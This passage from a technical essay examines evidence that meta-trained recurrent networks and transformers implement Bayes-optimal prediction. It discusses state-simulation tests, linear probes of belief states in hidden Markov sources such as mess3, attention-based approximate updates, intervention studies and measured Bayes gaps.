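The error is probably small. Lattimore studied a version of the index that takes account of the rounds remaining. That version isn't exactly optimal either. In a game of two pulls with normal rewards, it switches to the less uncertain arm once that arm's expected reward is 0.082 higher, when the optimal threshold is 0.116. But over 2,000 pulls with two arms, its results were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Neither comparison covers the infinite-horizon index in a 20-step game. Mikulik and colleagues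 report an absolute difference in reward, so their 0.005 per pull could even include networks that did better than the reference. The bandit networks therefore came close to a good player, but it is less certain how close they came to the best one. The state comparison is less affected, because the index player and the optimal player need the same information about each arm.

### One direction works better than the other

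Mikulik and colleagues tested an approximate version of simulation, because no one can check every state of a network that has infinitely many. They fed the same inputs to the network and the optimal machine and recorded their states. They reduced the network's state to its principal components, the directions in which it varied most, and kept as many components as there are numbers in the optimal machine's state (between two and four). After rescaling the components to equal variance, they trained a small neural network on 500 episodes to translate the states of one machine into those of the other, and tested it on 500 new episodes.

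The state distance is the mean squared error of this translation. On this scale, always guessing the average state gives a distance of 1. The output distance is the difference between the original machine's output and the output of the receiving machine when run from the translated state.

The test went well in the direction from network to optimal machine. For the uniform coin, the state distance fell from 0.343 before training to 0.031 after. The output distance was at most 0.013 in 13 of the 14 tasks, but it was 0.842 for the wide exponential. Mikulik and colleagues describe the results in this direction as "almost negligible", which is slightly generous given that exception.

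Translating states from the optimal machine to the network gave larger output distances than the reverse in 13 of the 14 tasks. For the uniform coin, the distance was nearly fifty times larger, though still well below the untrained level. Results were much worse for the bandits. In the bandit with wide normal rewards, a trained network acting from translated states missed the reference reward by 0.430 per pull, about as much as an untrained network. In the bandit with two uniform coins, the output distance rose during training.

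Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' sufficient statistics are not minimal, meaning that the networks keep more information than the task requires. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state in the optimal machine but might lead to two different states in the network, as in the memorising machine above. Merging those two states would not lower the training loss.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the bandit results very well. If the network's main components varied widely with the order of the observations, translating the optimal state into them should give a large error, but for the wide normal bandit the error was only 0.018. The problem may instead be the transplant, which sets the main components from the optimal state and replaces all the others with their averages over many episodes. The others held 8% of the variance in the network's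 state in this task, and a network can base its choices on directions in which its state varies little. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose payoffs change over time. They found the same asymmetry, this time in the state distance. The optimal states did not translate well into the states of the recurrent layers, even where the agents earned nearly optimal rewards. Extra memory in the recurrent layers explains this better than a faulty transplant does.

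### Why untrained networks pass part of the test

Networks with random weights also had low state distances in the bandits. For two uniform coins, the distance from the network to the optimal machine was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. For unequal coins, the distance rose from 0.028 before training to 0.040 after.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights combines each input with its memory in a complicated but fixed way, so different histories almost always lead to different states. The state therefore encodes the whole history, and a sufficiently flexible translator can compute the numbers of successes and failures from it. This makes the distance low even though the network hasn't counted anything. Kuo and colleagues saw the same effect in untrained recurrent layers.

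The output distance rules out these untrained networks, because their actions have little to do with the counts. But if a network behaves optimally and the counts can be worked out from its state, the output distance from network to optimal machine must also be low. In this direction, the test checks whether the network behaves well and whether the counts can be recovered from its memory, so a network that behaves optimally but records every flip in order would pass.

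### What the reviewers doubted

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one reviewer could not tell whether the structural findings were due to the learned translator. The translator was flexible, with about 8,600 adjustable weights to turn two numbers into two others for the coins, and about 134,000 to turn four into four for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues replied that the reduction to a few components restrains it, and that no translator can send one state to two places. The second point is right, but it only shows that flexibility cannot create a match when translating the optimal algorithm's states into the network's. The doubt still applies in the other direction, where the translator may be doing the counting instead of the network. The untrained networks are the natural control, since they had the same translator. Compared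 with them, the evidence is good for the coins, where training reduced the state distance by a factor of about ten or more, and weak for the bandits.

The same reviewer asked for an agent that sees only the last few observations, because if it failed the test, that would show the test can detect a wrong algorithm. The final paper's appendix includes such agents, built from networks without memory that receive a fixed window of recent steps. Short windows greatly reduced performance. With longer windows, performance nearly recovered on some tasks, such as the dice, but levelled off below the LSTM's on others. The appendix reports only these agents' scores and not how they do on the simulation test, so it doesn't show whether the test would detect them.

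Another reviewer asked what else the networks might have been expected to do on such simple problems, and which experiment would have revealed it. The final paper doesn't set out rival hypotheses. The reviewer was most interested in the failure to map optimal states to network states, because it might mean that the networks had learned accidental patterns that would cause errors outside the training distribution. In the paper's figures, the networks still do well when episodes are extended from 20 steps to 30. During the review, Mikulik and colleagues also ran networks for up to 1,000 steps and found that they generalised "surprisingly well". These tests lengthen the episodes but keep the same distribution of tasks, and they measure only behaviour.

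The most sceptical reviewer thought the inefficiency of training was perhaps the most surprising result. The bandit networks trained for 100 million steps to learn a policy that, for two coins, fits in a table of 10,626 entries. Their learning curves flatten after 100,000 to 10 million steps, which is still a lot of training. The reviewer also thought the networks' success was no evidence for the paper's broader suggestion that meta-learning can approximate Bayes-optimal agents where no tractable model exists. Even when a sufficient statistic is easy to track, it may be hard to work out the best action from it. In chess, the position on the board is enough to determine the best move, but programs still search ahead to find it.

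The final version made more modest claims, and three reviewers raised their scores. In its summary judgement, NeurIPS recommended acceptance but questioned whether problems with analytical solutions resemble "problems of real significance".

### What should count as implementing the optimal algorithm

If a network must have minimal states to count as implementing the optimal algorithm, few of these networks do. That requirement seems too strict for most purposes. A network that tracks the two counts and also stores the first flip has everything the optimal machine has and updates it in the same way, and the stored flip need never affect a forecast. Minimality matters if it makes the network more reliable elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it does.

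Kuo and colleagues compared agents trained by reward alone with predictive agents, whose recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward and passed its result to the policy through a narrow layer. Both kinds had a narrow layer of the same size, but the predictive agents' states in that layer were closer to the minimal ones, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers then trained both kinds on a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a treasure (a reward of 10). Listening carried a penalty of 1 and gave a clue that was right 70% of the time, and the tiger could move. When the clues became right 80% of the time, the predictive agents scored −15.9 without further training and the reward-only agents −25.6. However, the reward-only agents had apparently already fallen short of the optimum in the original game, so their states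 may not explain their lower score.

By the exact definition, the match must hold on every state the optimal machine can reach, even through histories the network never met in training. A network that counts correctly up to 20 flips and then loses track implements Laplace's rule for 20 flips, and leaving out that limit would be misleading. Mikulik and colleagues evaluated their translator on new episodes. Most of the 20-flip sequences in those episodes were new to the translator, since about a million are possible, but they all lead to the same 231 pairs of counts. Mikulik and colleagues report no simulation test on longer episodes, which would show whether the network keeps counting correctly.

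The simplicity of the translation is the hardest of these conditions to settle. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) argues that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the alignment chosen between their variables. With enough freedom in that choice, the claim that it does becomes empty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted translations can map any network to any algorithm.

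Sutter and colleagues' proof concerns a test based on interventions, which looks stricter than reading states from the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the underlying idea that a network and an algorithm match if they have the same counterfactual behaviour. Researchers change an internal value in the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues applied this test to language models with random weights, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. With flexible translations between the models' internal values and the algorithm's, the outputs changed as predicted 100% of the time, even though the models could not do the task.

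Mikulik and colleagues also intervened when they put optimal states into a trained network. The intervention failed badly in most of the bandit tasks even though the translator was flexible, so a flexible translator does not guarantee that a network passes their version of the test. They fitted the translator to match states and checked the outputs only afterwards, whereas Sutter and colleagues fitted theirs to make the interventions succeed.

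The two senses of optimality differ only if we require minimality (merged states) or a simple translation. Otherwise, every exactly optimal predictor implements the optimal algorithm by definition. No principle determines how simple the translation must be, as Sutter and colleagues admit, but the simplicity of translations can be compared. They found that the translation needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. A claim that training produced the optimal algorithm should therefore include the simplest translation that works and the result of applying it to an untrained network.

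### Comparing two trained networks

The simulation test doesn't require either machine to be optimal. Mikulik and colleagues suggest using it to compare trained agents with each other on tasks where nobody knows the optimum, and perhaps to sort agents into classes so that findings about one agent apply to the rest of its class. The test is a sensible way to sort agents, but it is much weaker as evidence of optimality, because two suboptimal networks can match each other.

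Suppose someone trains many networks by the same recipe, with different random starts. After a given history, let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the forecasts of two of them, $\bar q$ and $\sigma^2$ the mean and variance over all such networks, and $b$ the optimal forecast. Then

$$\mathbb{E}(q_1-q_2)^2 = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}(q_1-b)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\bar q - b)^2.$$

Comparing networks with each other measures only $\sigma^2$, the part of the error due to the random start, because the shared error, $\bar q - b$, cancels out. If every run ended at the frequency rule, all the networks would predict 2/3 after heads, heads, tails, and each would have a squared error of 0.0044. Their expected log loss would be infinite even if they kept exactly the same two counts and could simulate each other.

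Disagreement between outputs is more informative. If two networks forecast 0.55 and 0.65 after the same history, at least one is wrong by 0.05 or more and loses over 0.007 bits on that forecast. But networks with different internal states can both be optimal. Suppose one network keeps the counts of heads and tails and the first flip, while another keeps the counts and the last flip. Both can forecast optimally, yet neither simulates the other, because each merges some histories that the other separates. Only the first network separates heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, and only the second separates heads-tails-heads from heads-heads-tails.

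Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that they are optimal when they differ in design, loss or training tasks, because networks that share these can also share the errors they produce. Kuo and colleagues give an example in a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout reveals which arm pays 5. The best policy is to pull the eleventh arm once and then stay with the arm it identifies. Agents trained by reward alone learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information it gave them. Comparing several of these agents with each other could have shown close agreement without revealing the fault. Agents that also learned to predict found the best policy, and their higher reward would have proved the others suboptimal even if nobody had known what the best policy was.

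## Evidence from a network's internal states

A test that looks for counts of heads and tails in a network's internal states is easy to pass, because one can compute the counts from almost any record of the flips. A source whose hidden state keeps changing allows a harder test, because the order of the observations matters and an optimal predictor's belief states can form patterns that a network is unlikely to show by accident.

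### Belief updating with a changing hidden state

A hidden Markov model is a random source with a hidden state. At each step the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the source emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the hidden state. The predictor receives only the symbols. Much of the research uses an example called mess3, with three states and the symbols A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability $1-2x$ or moves to either of the other two with probability $x$ each. The new state then emits its own symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability $\alpha$, and each of the other two symbols with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

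These rules are the same in every sequence, so the hidden state plays the part that the unknown task played before. The belief state $b$ is a list of three probabilities, and after symbol $z$ Bayes' rule changes it to

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(z)}}{b\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(z)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the source moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits $z$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

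With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the belief is 1/3 for each state before any symbols and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after an A. The state may change before the next symbol, which moves the belief closer to uniform, to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next symbol is B, which the three states emit with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, multiplying the belief by these probabilities gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052). Dividing by the sum, 0.304, gives the new belief (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The same two symbols in the other order would give (0.513, 0.316, 0.171), so the counts of A, B and C are not a sufficient statistic.

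Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Applying the three maps repeatedly produces a fractal set of possible beliefs.

### Reading beliefs with a linear probe

A linear probe is a set of weighted sums that estimate some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Researchers record the activations $a$ and calculate the true belief $b$ for each input, then choose $W$ and $c$ to minimise the mean squared error of $b \approx Wa + c$ across all inputs. With 64 activations and three beliefs, the probe has 195 adjustable numbers. The translator that Mikulik and colleagues used for the coins has about 8,600, so the probe is much less able to compute the beliefs itself.

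If the probe works on new inputs, the activations encode the belief in a form that can be recovered with weighted sums. This doesn't show that training produced the encoding, or that the network uses it. If the probe fails, the activations may still encode the belief in a more complicated way.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) started this line of work in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer to predict the next mess3 symbol and probed its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. They found the fractal in the last layer. It emerged gradually during training and remained when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe's outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

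For mess3, the picture adds less to the behavioural evidence than it seems to. With the settings above, the optimal probability of an A on the next step is $0.26 + 0.22\,b_1$, and the same holds for the other symbols. The belief can therefore be calculated from the optimal forecast, so the last layer of any network that forecasts well must contain the belief in some form. The probe also shows that this form is linear.

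Their other source is more informative. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and then starts again. An optimal predictor has to work out where it is in the cycle, and it can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol forecast. The probe failed on each layer separately but succeeded on the activations of all layers together. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched the distances between the true ones with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol forecasts. So the network preserves distinctions that don't affect the next forecast but may matter later. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves this task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly, so the task itself doesn't require a linear encoding. They acknowledge that they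 did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates.

On other sources, training may contribute less to a probe's success. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states and six symbols. Where the symbols revealed most about the state, a probe explained 92.5% of the variation in the beliefs. Its average divergence from the true beliefs was 0.042 bits for the trained networks, 0.046 for untrained networks of the same design, and 0.039 when the probe received only the last four symbols. Where the symbols revealed less, the probe did more than twice as well with the last four symbols as with either network. The untrained networks show the same reservoir effect that Mikulik and colleagues saw in theirs.

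The comparison is somewhat biased against training, which stopped as soon as a network came within 0.029 bits per symbol of the Bayes-optimal loss. When the symbols revealed least about the hidden state, a network could satisfy this rule with hardly any learning. The published emission probabilities imply that even knowing the hidden state would improve forecasts by only about 0.027 bits, so a network could ignore the history and still meet the threshold. The mess3 result is stronger on this point because the probe's error fell during training.

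Ordinary text has no known hidden state to probe for, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added one. A language model wrote text while a hidden variable pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The variable moved at random between neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text and probed it for the exact belief about the variable. The best layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other direction, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current direction, and only the remaining 0.08 can reflect having learned how the variable moves.

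### How attention approximates the update

The exact update is a chain in which each belief depends on the one before. An attention layer works on all positions in parallel and adds up a contribution from each earlier symbol. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, derived what such a layer should compute if it has to treat the symbols separately:

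$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols, and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is what someone who had seen only the symbol at position $s$ would believe about $S_d$. (The paper also writes this with a transition matrix normalised row by row. That isn't the same conditional probability, but for mess3 it changes only the scale.)

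In mess3, a symbol from $n$ steps back counts $(1-3x)^n$ times as much as the latest one, because the hidden state may have moved since. With $x = 0.15$ the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.30 and so on. After A and then B:

- B contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133).
- A contributes 0.55 times (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), which is (0.147, −0.073, −0.073).
- Adding both to 1/3 for each state gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), compared with the exact belief (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

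The result is close here, but it is not always a valid probability distribution. With $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the same two symbols give state 3 a value of −0.14.

The theory predicts that attention in a trained network shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ with each step back, whatever the symbols are, and that the vectors attention adds for the three symbols point to the corners of a triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both in one-layer transformers. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained update and differed from the belief fractal. The layer's fully connected part, which processes each position separately, then transformed this fractal into something close to the exact beliefs. The match after attention was best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside that range. The theory also predicted the wrong sign for the symbol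 embeddings at the first two positions, an error that Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain.

The most convincing evidence comes from sources with $x$ above 1/3, where the theory predicts from the source alone when a network will fail. This is a harder test than matching a picture. In these sources the hidden state tends to change, so an A one step back is evidence against state 1, and $1-3x$ is negative. Because attention weights cannot be negative, the theory predicts that a single attention head (a unit with its own set of attention weights) will fail, and that two heads can succeed by contributing in opposite directions. In the experiments, networks with one head forecast worse and represented the beliefs incompletely, and adding a second head fixed both problems.

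The conference version of the paper extends the analysis to several layers. According to Piotrowski and colleagues, later layers refine the first approximation. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a deeper transformer with 2.68 million weights matched the entropy of the exact update for a hidden Markov model to within 0.000075 bits on average, over the 20 steps it was trained for. But entropy measures only how uncertain a forecast is, and two equally uncertain forecasts can favour different symbols.

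### Where long training leads

If training kept bringing a network closer to the exact beliefs, a probe's error would keep falling. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on mess3 with $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$ for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues did. The probe's error and the gap between the prediction loss and the Bayes-optimal loss fell together, both roughly as power laws, so each tenfold increase in steps divided each quantity by about a constant factor.

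In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error for one of these networks fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to begin levelling off. Had the run ended at about 30 million steps, the network would have looked as if it were approaching the Bayesian solution.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network approaches a representation it can realise, which lies near the Bayesian one but differs from it. Let $g_n$ be the activations after $n$ steps, $u$ the activations they converge to, and $v = u + \delta$ an exact encoding of the beliefs. Then

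$$\|g_n - v\|^2 = \|g_n - u\|^2 - 2\,(g_n - u)\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

Early on, the first term dominates and the error falls. In the end, only $\|\delta\|^2$ remains. In between, the activations may pass close to $v$ on their way to $u$, so the error can fall below $\|\delta\|^2$ before rising to it.

Farrugia-Roberts worked out this model after seeing the error turn but before it levelled off, so the model did predict the levelling-off, though only loosely. A simplified version of the model did not fit the measured curve, and the evidence comes from a single network. The probe's error could also rise for another reason, and measuring that error alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The network is trained to produce accurate log probabilities, which its output map computes as weighted sums of the last layer's activations, whereas the probe is fitted to give the probabilities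 themselves as weighted sums. A network could therefore improve its forecasts while its encoding of the beliefs becomes slightly less linear, which would raise the probe's error.

### Near-optimal forecasts from a different rule

A rule that is close to the Bayesian one but not identical is easy to find. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the new rule adds to scores instead. It keeps one score for each of the three mess3 states, starting at zero. With the first settings ($x = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.6$), it multiplies all the scores by 0.55 at each new symbol, then adds 1.10, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.2, to the score of that symbol's own state. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all three.

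After A and then B, the scores are 0.60, 1.10 and 0, which give the probabilities (0.314, 0.515, 0.172), almost the same as the exact belief. After a long run of As, the rule gives state 1 a probability of 0.852 instead of the exact 0.818. This error adds less than 0.0002 bits to the loss on the next forecast.

*Linear Recurrent Networks Approximate Optimal Filtering in Hidden Markov Models* reports that recurrent networks with a purely linear memory and a softmax output came close to optimal prediction, whether researchers set the weights by hand or the networks learned them. The trained networks' memory also contained the probabilities of the hidden states, which the networks had never received. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* proves that a linear rule can reproduce the logarithms of these probabilities exactly, up to a shared constant,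 if the hidden state moves deterministically. When the state moves at random, the exact update has to add probabilities from several states before taking the logarithm, and no linear rule can do that in general.

Near-optimal forecasts and decodable beliefs are therefore not enough to show that a network carries out the textbook update. The linear rule is also relevant to the transformers. In the account of Piotrowski and colleagues, attention computes a fading sum of past symbols, and the linear rule's scores are the same sum except for a constant and a change of scale. With the settings used here, multiplying the constrained belief by 2.75 and applying softmax gives exactly the linear rule's probabilities. A fully connected layer that approximates this function would thus get close to the exact beliefs using attention's output. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open what function their trained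 networks compute in that layer.

### From decoding to use

To test whether a network uses a belief, researchers intervene on its activations so that the probe decodes a different one. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the mess3 network that Shai and colleagues trained. They compared an ordinary regression probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and directions found by searching for interventions that work.

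| Source of the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the beliefs best was almost useless for changing the forecasts. The reason is in the regression formula. Along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $k$ with the belief, the fitted weight is

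$$w = \frac{k}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight, whether or not the network reads it. The variance along the ordinary probe's directions was about 0.00000001, compared with about 5 for the penalised probe.

Shai and colleagues used ordinary regression, so some of the fine detail in their fractal probably comes from directions the network doesn't use. But the penalised probe still recovers the beliefs fairly well, and intervening on what it recovers changes the forecasts correctly. This is good evidence that the output depends on something like the belief, even though Emneby and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by how well the interventions worked.

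They intervened at the end of the network, where only the output map remains, so the test doesn't show how the network arrives at its beliefs. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, for the most revealing symbols, swapping activations between inputs that the method assigned to different hidden states changed the forecast 27 times as much as swapping between inputs assigned to the same state. This test has the same limitation, because Abdullah X swapped whole activations after the last layer, which amounts to swapping the forecasts.

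Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, intervened in every layer of Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model that had to learn each source's rules from the prompt. On a source with slow changes and noisy symbols, they could decode the belief from the first three layers, but even replacing a whole activation there with one from another history did not steer the forecast, though it did in later layers. The early replacements probably failed because later layers could still get the original symbols from other positions through attention. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also decodable, but none of the interventions steered the forecast, which is consistent with the model's poor forecasts on the task.

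Dai and colleagues also used interventions to compare algorithms. Intervening on the estimates of a predictor that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols affected the forecasts more than intervening on those of the other algorithms they tested. They conclude that language models approximate the optimum with a limited window, even where older symbols would improve the forecast. A small transformer that they trained on a single source behaved similarly, closely matching the best linear rule for the last eight symbols. This fits the constrained update, in which a symbol's influence also fades with distance. But such interventions can rank only the algorithms that researchers choose to test.

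### Reverse-engineering without a known optimum

These researchers could all calculate the beliefs they were looking for, but nobody can do that for natural language. Shai and colleagues expect that the exact belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A transformer could then hold only a compressed version, and nobody knows what information that version would keep.

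Without a known solution to look for, researchers have to start from the network itself. A common method trains a second network to stand in for part of the first, built so that only a few of its internal features are active at once and people can label them. Ladner and Althoff (2026) argue in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such stand-ins are unreliable. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the worst layer of a stand-in for GPT-2, the overlap (shared features as a fraction of all features in either set) was 0.27 after the synonym swap and 0.05 after a language model rephrased the whole sentence. Other stand-ins had worst-layer overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70 after a single synonym swap.

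The formal part of their argument bounds the largest difference between a stand-in and the computation it replaces, over a region around a sentence's activations. For GPT-2, the proven upper bound grew in later layers. The lower bound, which came from actual inputs, also grew, so looseness in the proof cannot fully explain the increase.

These limits apply to particular stand-ins and don't prove that reverse-engineering must fail, despite the paper's title. Ladner and Althoff's own results provide two of the best arguments against that broader conclusion. First, training a stand-in to take the bound into account reduced the bound by about 90%. Second, GPT-2 changed its prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements, so a faithful description would have to change as well. Even so, they could guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features for the retrained stand-in.

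Another reply is to study the network directly, as the work on mess3 does, although Ladner and Althoff point out that methods for tracing the active parts of a network do not yet scale to the largest language models. Direct study also has a formal limit, because Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm can be matched to any network if the translation between them is unrestricted. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, and discuss combining internal evidence with behavioural tests.

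Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start from a known algorithm instead of searching a trained network for one. They set a network's weights to carry out an algorithm for classifying textures, then train it while limiting how far the weights can move. The trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation, and their bound on the gap between its error on the training data and on new data grows in proportion to that limit. This makes it easier to say what the network computes, but someone has to supply the algorithm, which is not guaranteed to be the best one for the task.

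Even a complete and correct description of a network's algorithm would not establish whether a better one exists, but it can help researchers decide where to look. If a network uses only the last eight symbols, for example, they can build a predictor that uses more and run both on new sequences from the same source. If the new predictor has a reliably lower loss, the network has a positive Bayes gap.

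## How far trained predictors fall short when the optimum can be computed

When researchers can compute the optimal forecast, they can measure the size of a trained network's Bayes gap, which they can't do just by beating the network with another predictor. They can then vary the network, its training or the length of its input to find out what causes the gap. Feder and Urbanke made the most detailed measurements so far, comparing transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor on six kinds of source.

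### The sources and the reference

One kind of source is the coin, from the uniform mint or the two-coin mint. The others are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one. A chain is described by a table with one row of probabilities for each current symbol, and every sequence comes from a newly drawn table. The sources differ in how the rows are related:

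- **Known encoding.** Each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of coordinates with eight values each, and the two coordinates change independently. A predictor that uses this has 112 free probabilities to estimate instead of 4,032.
- **Hidden encoding.** This is the 16-symbol source from the first section, with its secret table of pairs. The two coordinates have two and eight values.
- **Uniform base.** The 64 rows share only a number called the depth, which controls how strongly each row favours a few symbols.
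- **Shared base.** Every row is a distorted copy of one unknown list of symbol frequencies, so whatever follows one symbol is also evidence about what follows the others.
- **Mixture.** Each sequence comes from the known-encoding, uniform-base or shared-base source, with equal probability, and the predictor isn't told which.

To draw a row of depth $L$, Feder and Urbanke take $L$ random probability vectors, multiply them symbol by symbol and rescale the product to sum to 1. At depth one with a uniform base, the optimal forecast is a version of Laplace's rule. If the current symbol has occurred $k$ times before and symbol $b$ followed it $m$ of those times, the next symbol is $b$ with probability $(m+1)/(k+d)$, where $d$ is the number of symbols. At greater depths, the forecast is a ratio of two integrals over a single variable, which a computer evaluates on a grid. The shared base is the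 hardest case because 64 symbols can be ranked by frequency in about $10^{89}$ ways. For longer sequences from that source, Feder and Urbanke sample from the posterior and accept an average only if its estimated numerical error is below 0.0034 bits.

### The gaps in bits

For coins, the total gap over 256 forecasts was 0.0017 bits for one mint and −0.0002 bits for the other, both within about one standard error of zero.

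With a known encoding, a two-layer transformer came within 0.009 bits of the optimum after 1,024 symbols, although its gap had reached 0.124 bits after 32 symbols. The hidden encoding was much harder. The table gives the regret on the forecast after 1,024 symbols and the total gap over all 1,024 forecasts, for two training runs each.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret (bits) | Total gap (bits) |
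|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | – | 0.038 | 0 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 | 108, 105 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 | 100, 99 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 | 94, 56 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 | 89, 37 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 | 9.6, 8.5 |

A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 symbols as unrelated has a regret of 0.124 bits. The two-layer networks did worse than that with the smaller amount of training, so their final regret is no evidence that they had discovered the pairs. The eight-layer networks had clearly discovered them.

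The totals are easier to judge against the loss from having to infer the encoding. Over the sequence, the Bayesian predictor loses 27.5 bits more than a predictor that is told the encoding, close to the maximum of 27.95 bits, which is the logarithm of the number of essentially different encodings. The eight-layer networks exceeded the Bayesian predictor's loss by about a third of that 27.5 bits, and the two-layer networks with less training exceeded it by nearly four times as much.

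The eight-layer networks also look closer to optimal when judged only on their final forecast. After 256 symbols their gaps were 0.025 and 0.022 bits, about ten times as large as at the end. Feder and Urbanke attribute this to the middle of the sequence being the hardest part. Early on, the evidence hardly favours any encoding, and at the end it points to one, but in between the optimal forecast has to weigh many candidates.

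### Too small, undertrained or unlucky

In the first run, four times as much training reduced the two-layer networks' gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. Feder and Urbanke interpret the remaining gap as a limit set by the networks' size.

The four-layer runs cast doubt on that inference. In the first run the gap also stalled, at 0.071 bits with less training and 0.069 with more. The second run, with the same design and amount of data, reached a gap of 0.019 bits. Since a four-layer network can do that well, at least 0.050 bits of the first run's gap must come from training, and a loss that stops falling doesn't show that a network is too small. The extra training also used the final learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of the original training, which was a tenth of the peak rate. This may have made it hard for the networks to move away from a poor solution.

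The evidence on training budget has a similar weakness. The eight-layer networks' gap fell from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits when the training data doubled in one run, close to the inverse proportion that Feder and Urbanke's theory predicts. But the first figure apparently comes from halfway through the same run, when the learning rate was still more than five times its final value, and lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss even without more data. A fair test would train separate networks on each amount of data, each with a complete learning-rate schedule.

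The best evidence for the effect of size comes from the known encoding and the uniform base. Feder and Urbanke enlarged the network but kept the amount of data and the schedule fixed, which separates the effect of size from that of training budget. The largest gap fell from 0.124 to 0.044 and 0.049 bits on the first source, and from 0.087 to 0.037 and 0.041 on the second. The larger networks had twice the width as well as twice the layers, and more than six times as many weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and width. It also doesn't show that the small network couldn't represent a better predictor, since larger networks may learn faster from the same data.

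### Predicting a network's mistakes

Many different predictors can have nearly the same average loss on the training distribution. To distinguish them, Feder and Urbanke tested trained networks under conditions that the training data rarely or never contained. Under these conditions, the Bayesian predictor still assumes the training distribution and makes errors of a size we can calculate. We wouldn't expect a network that had learned another good way to forecast to make the same errors. Low training loss wouldn't require them either, because these conditions have almost no weight in the average.

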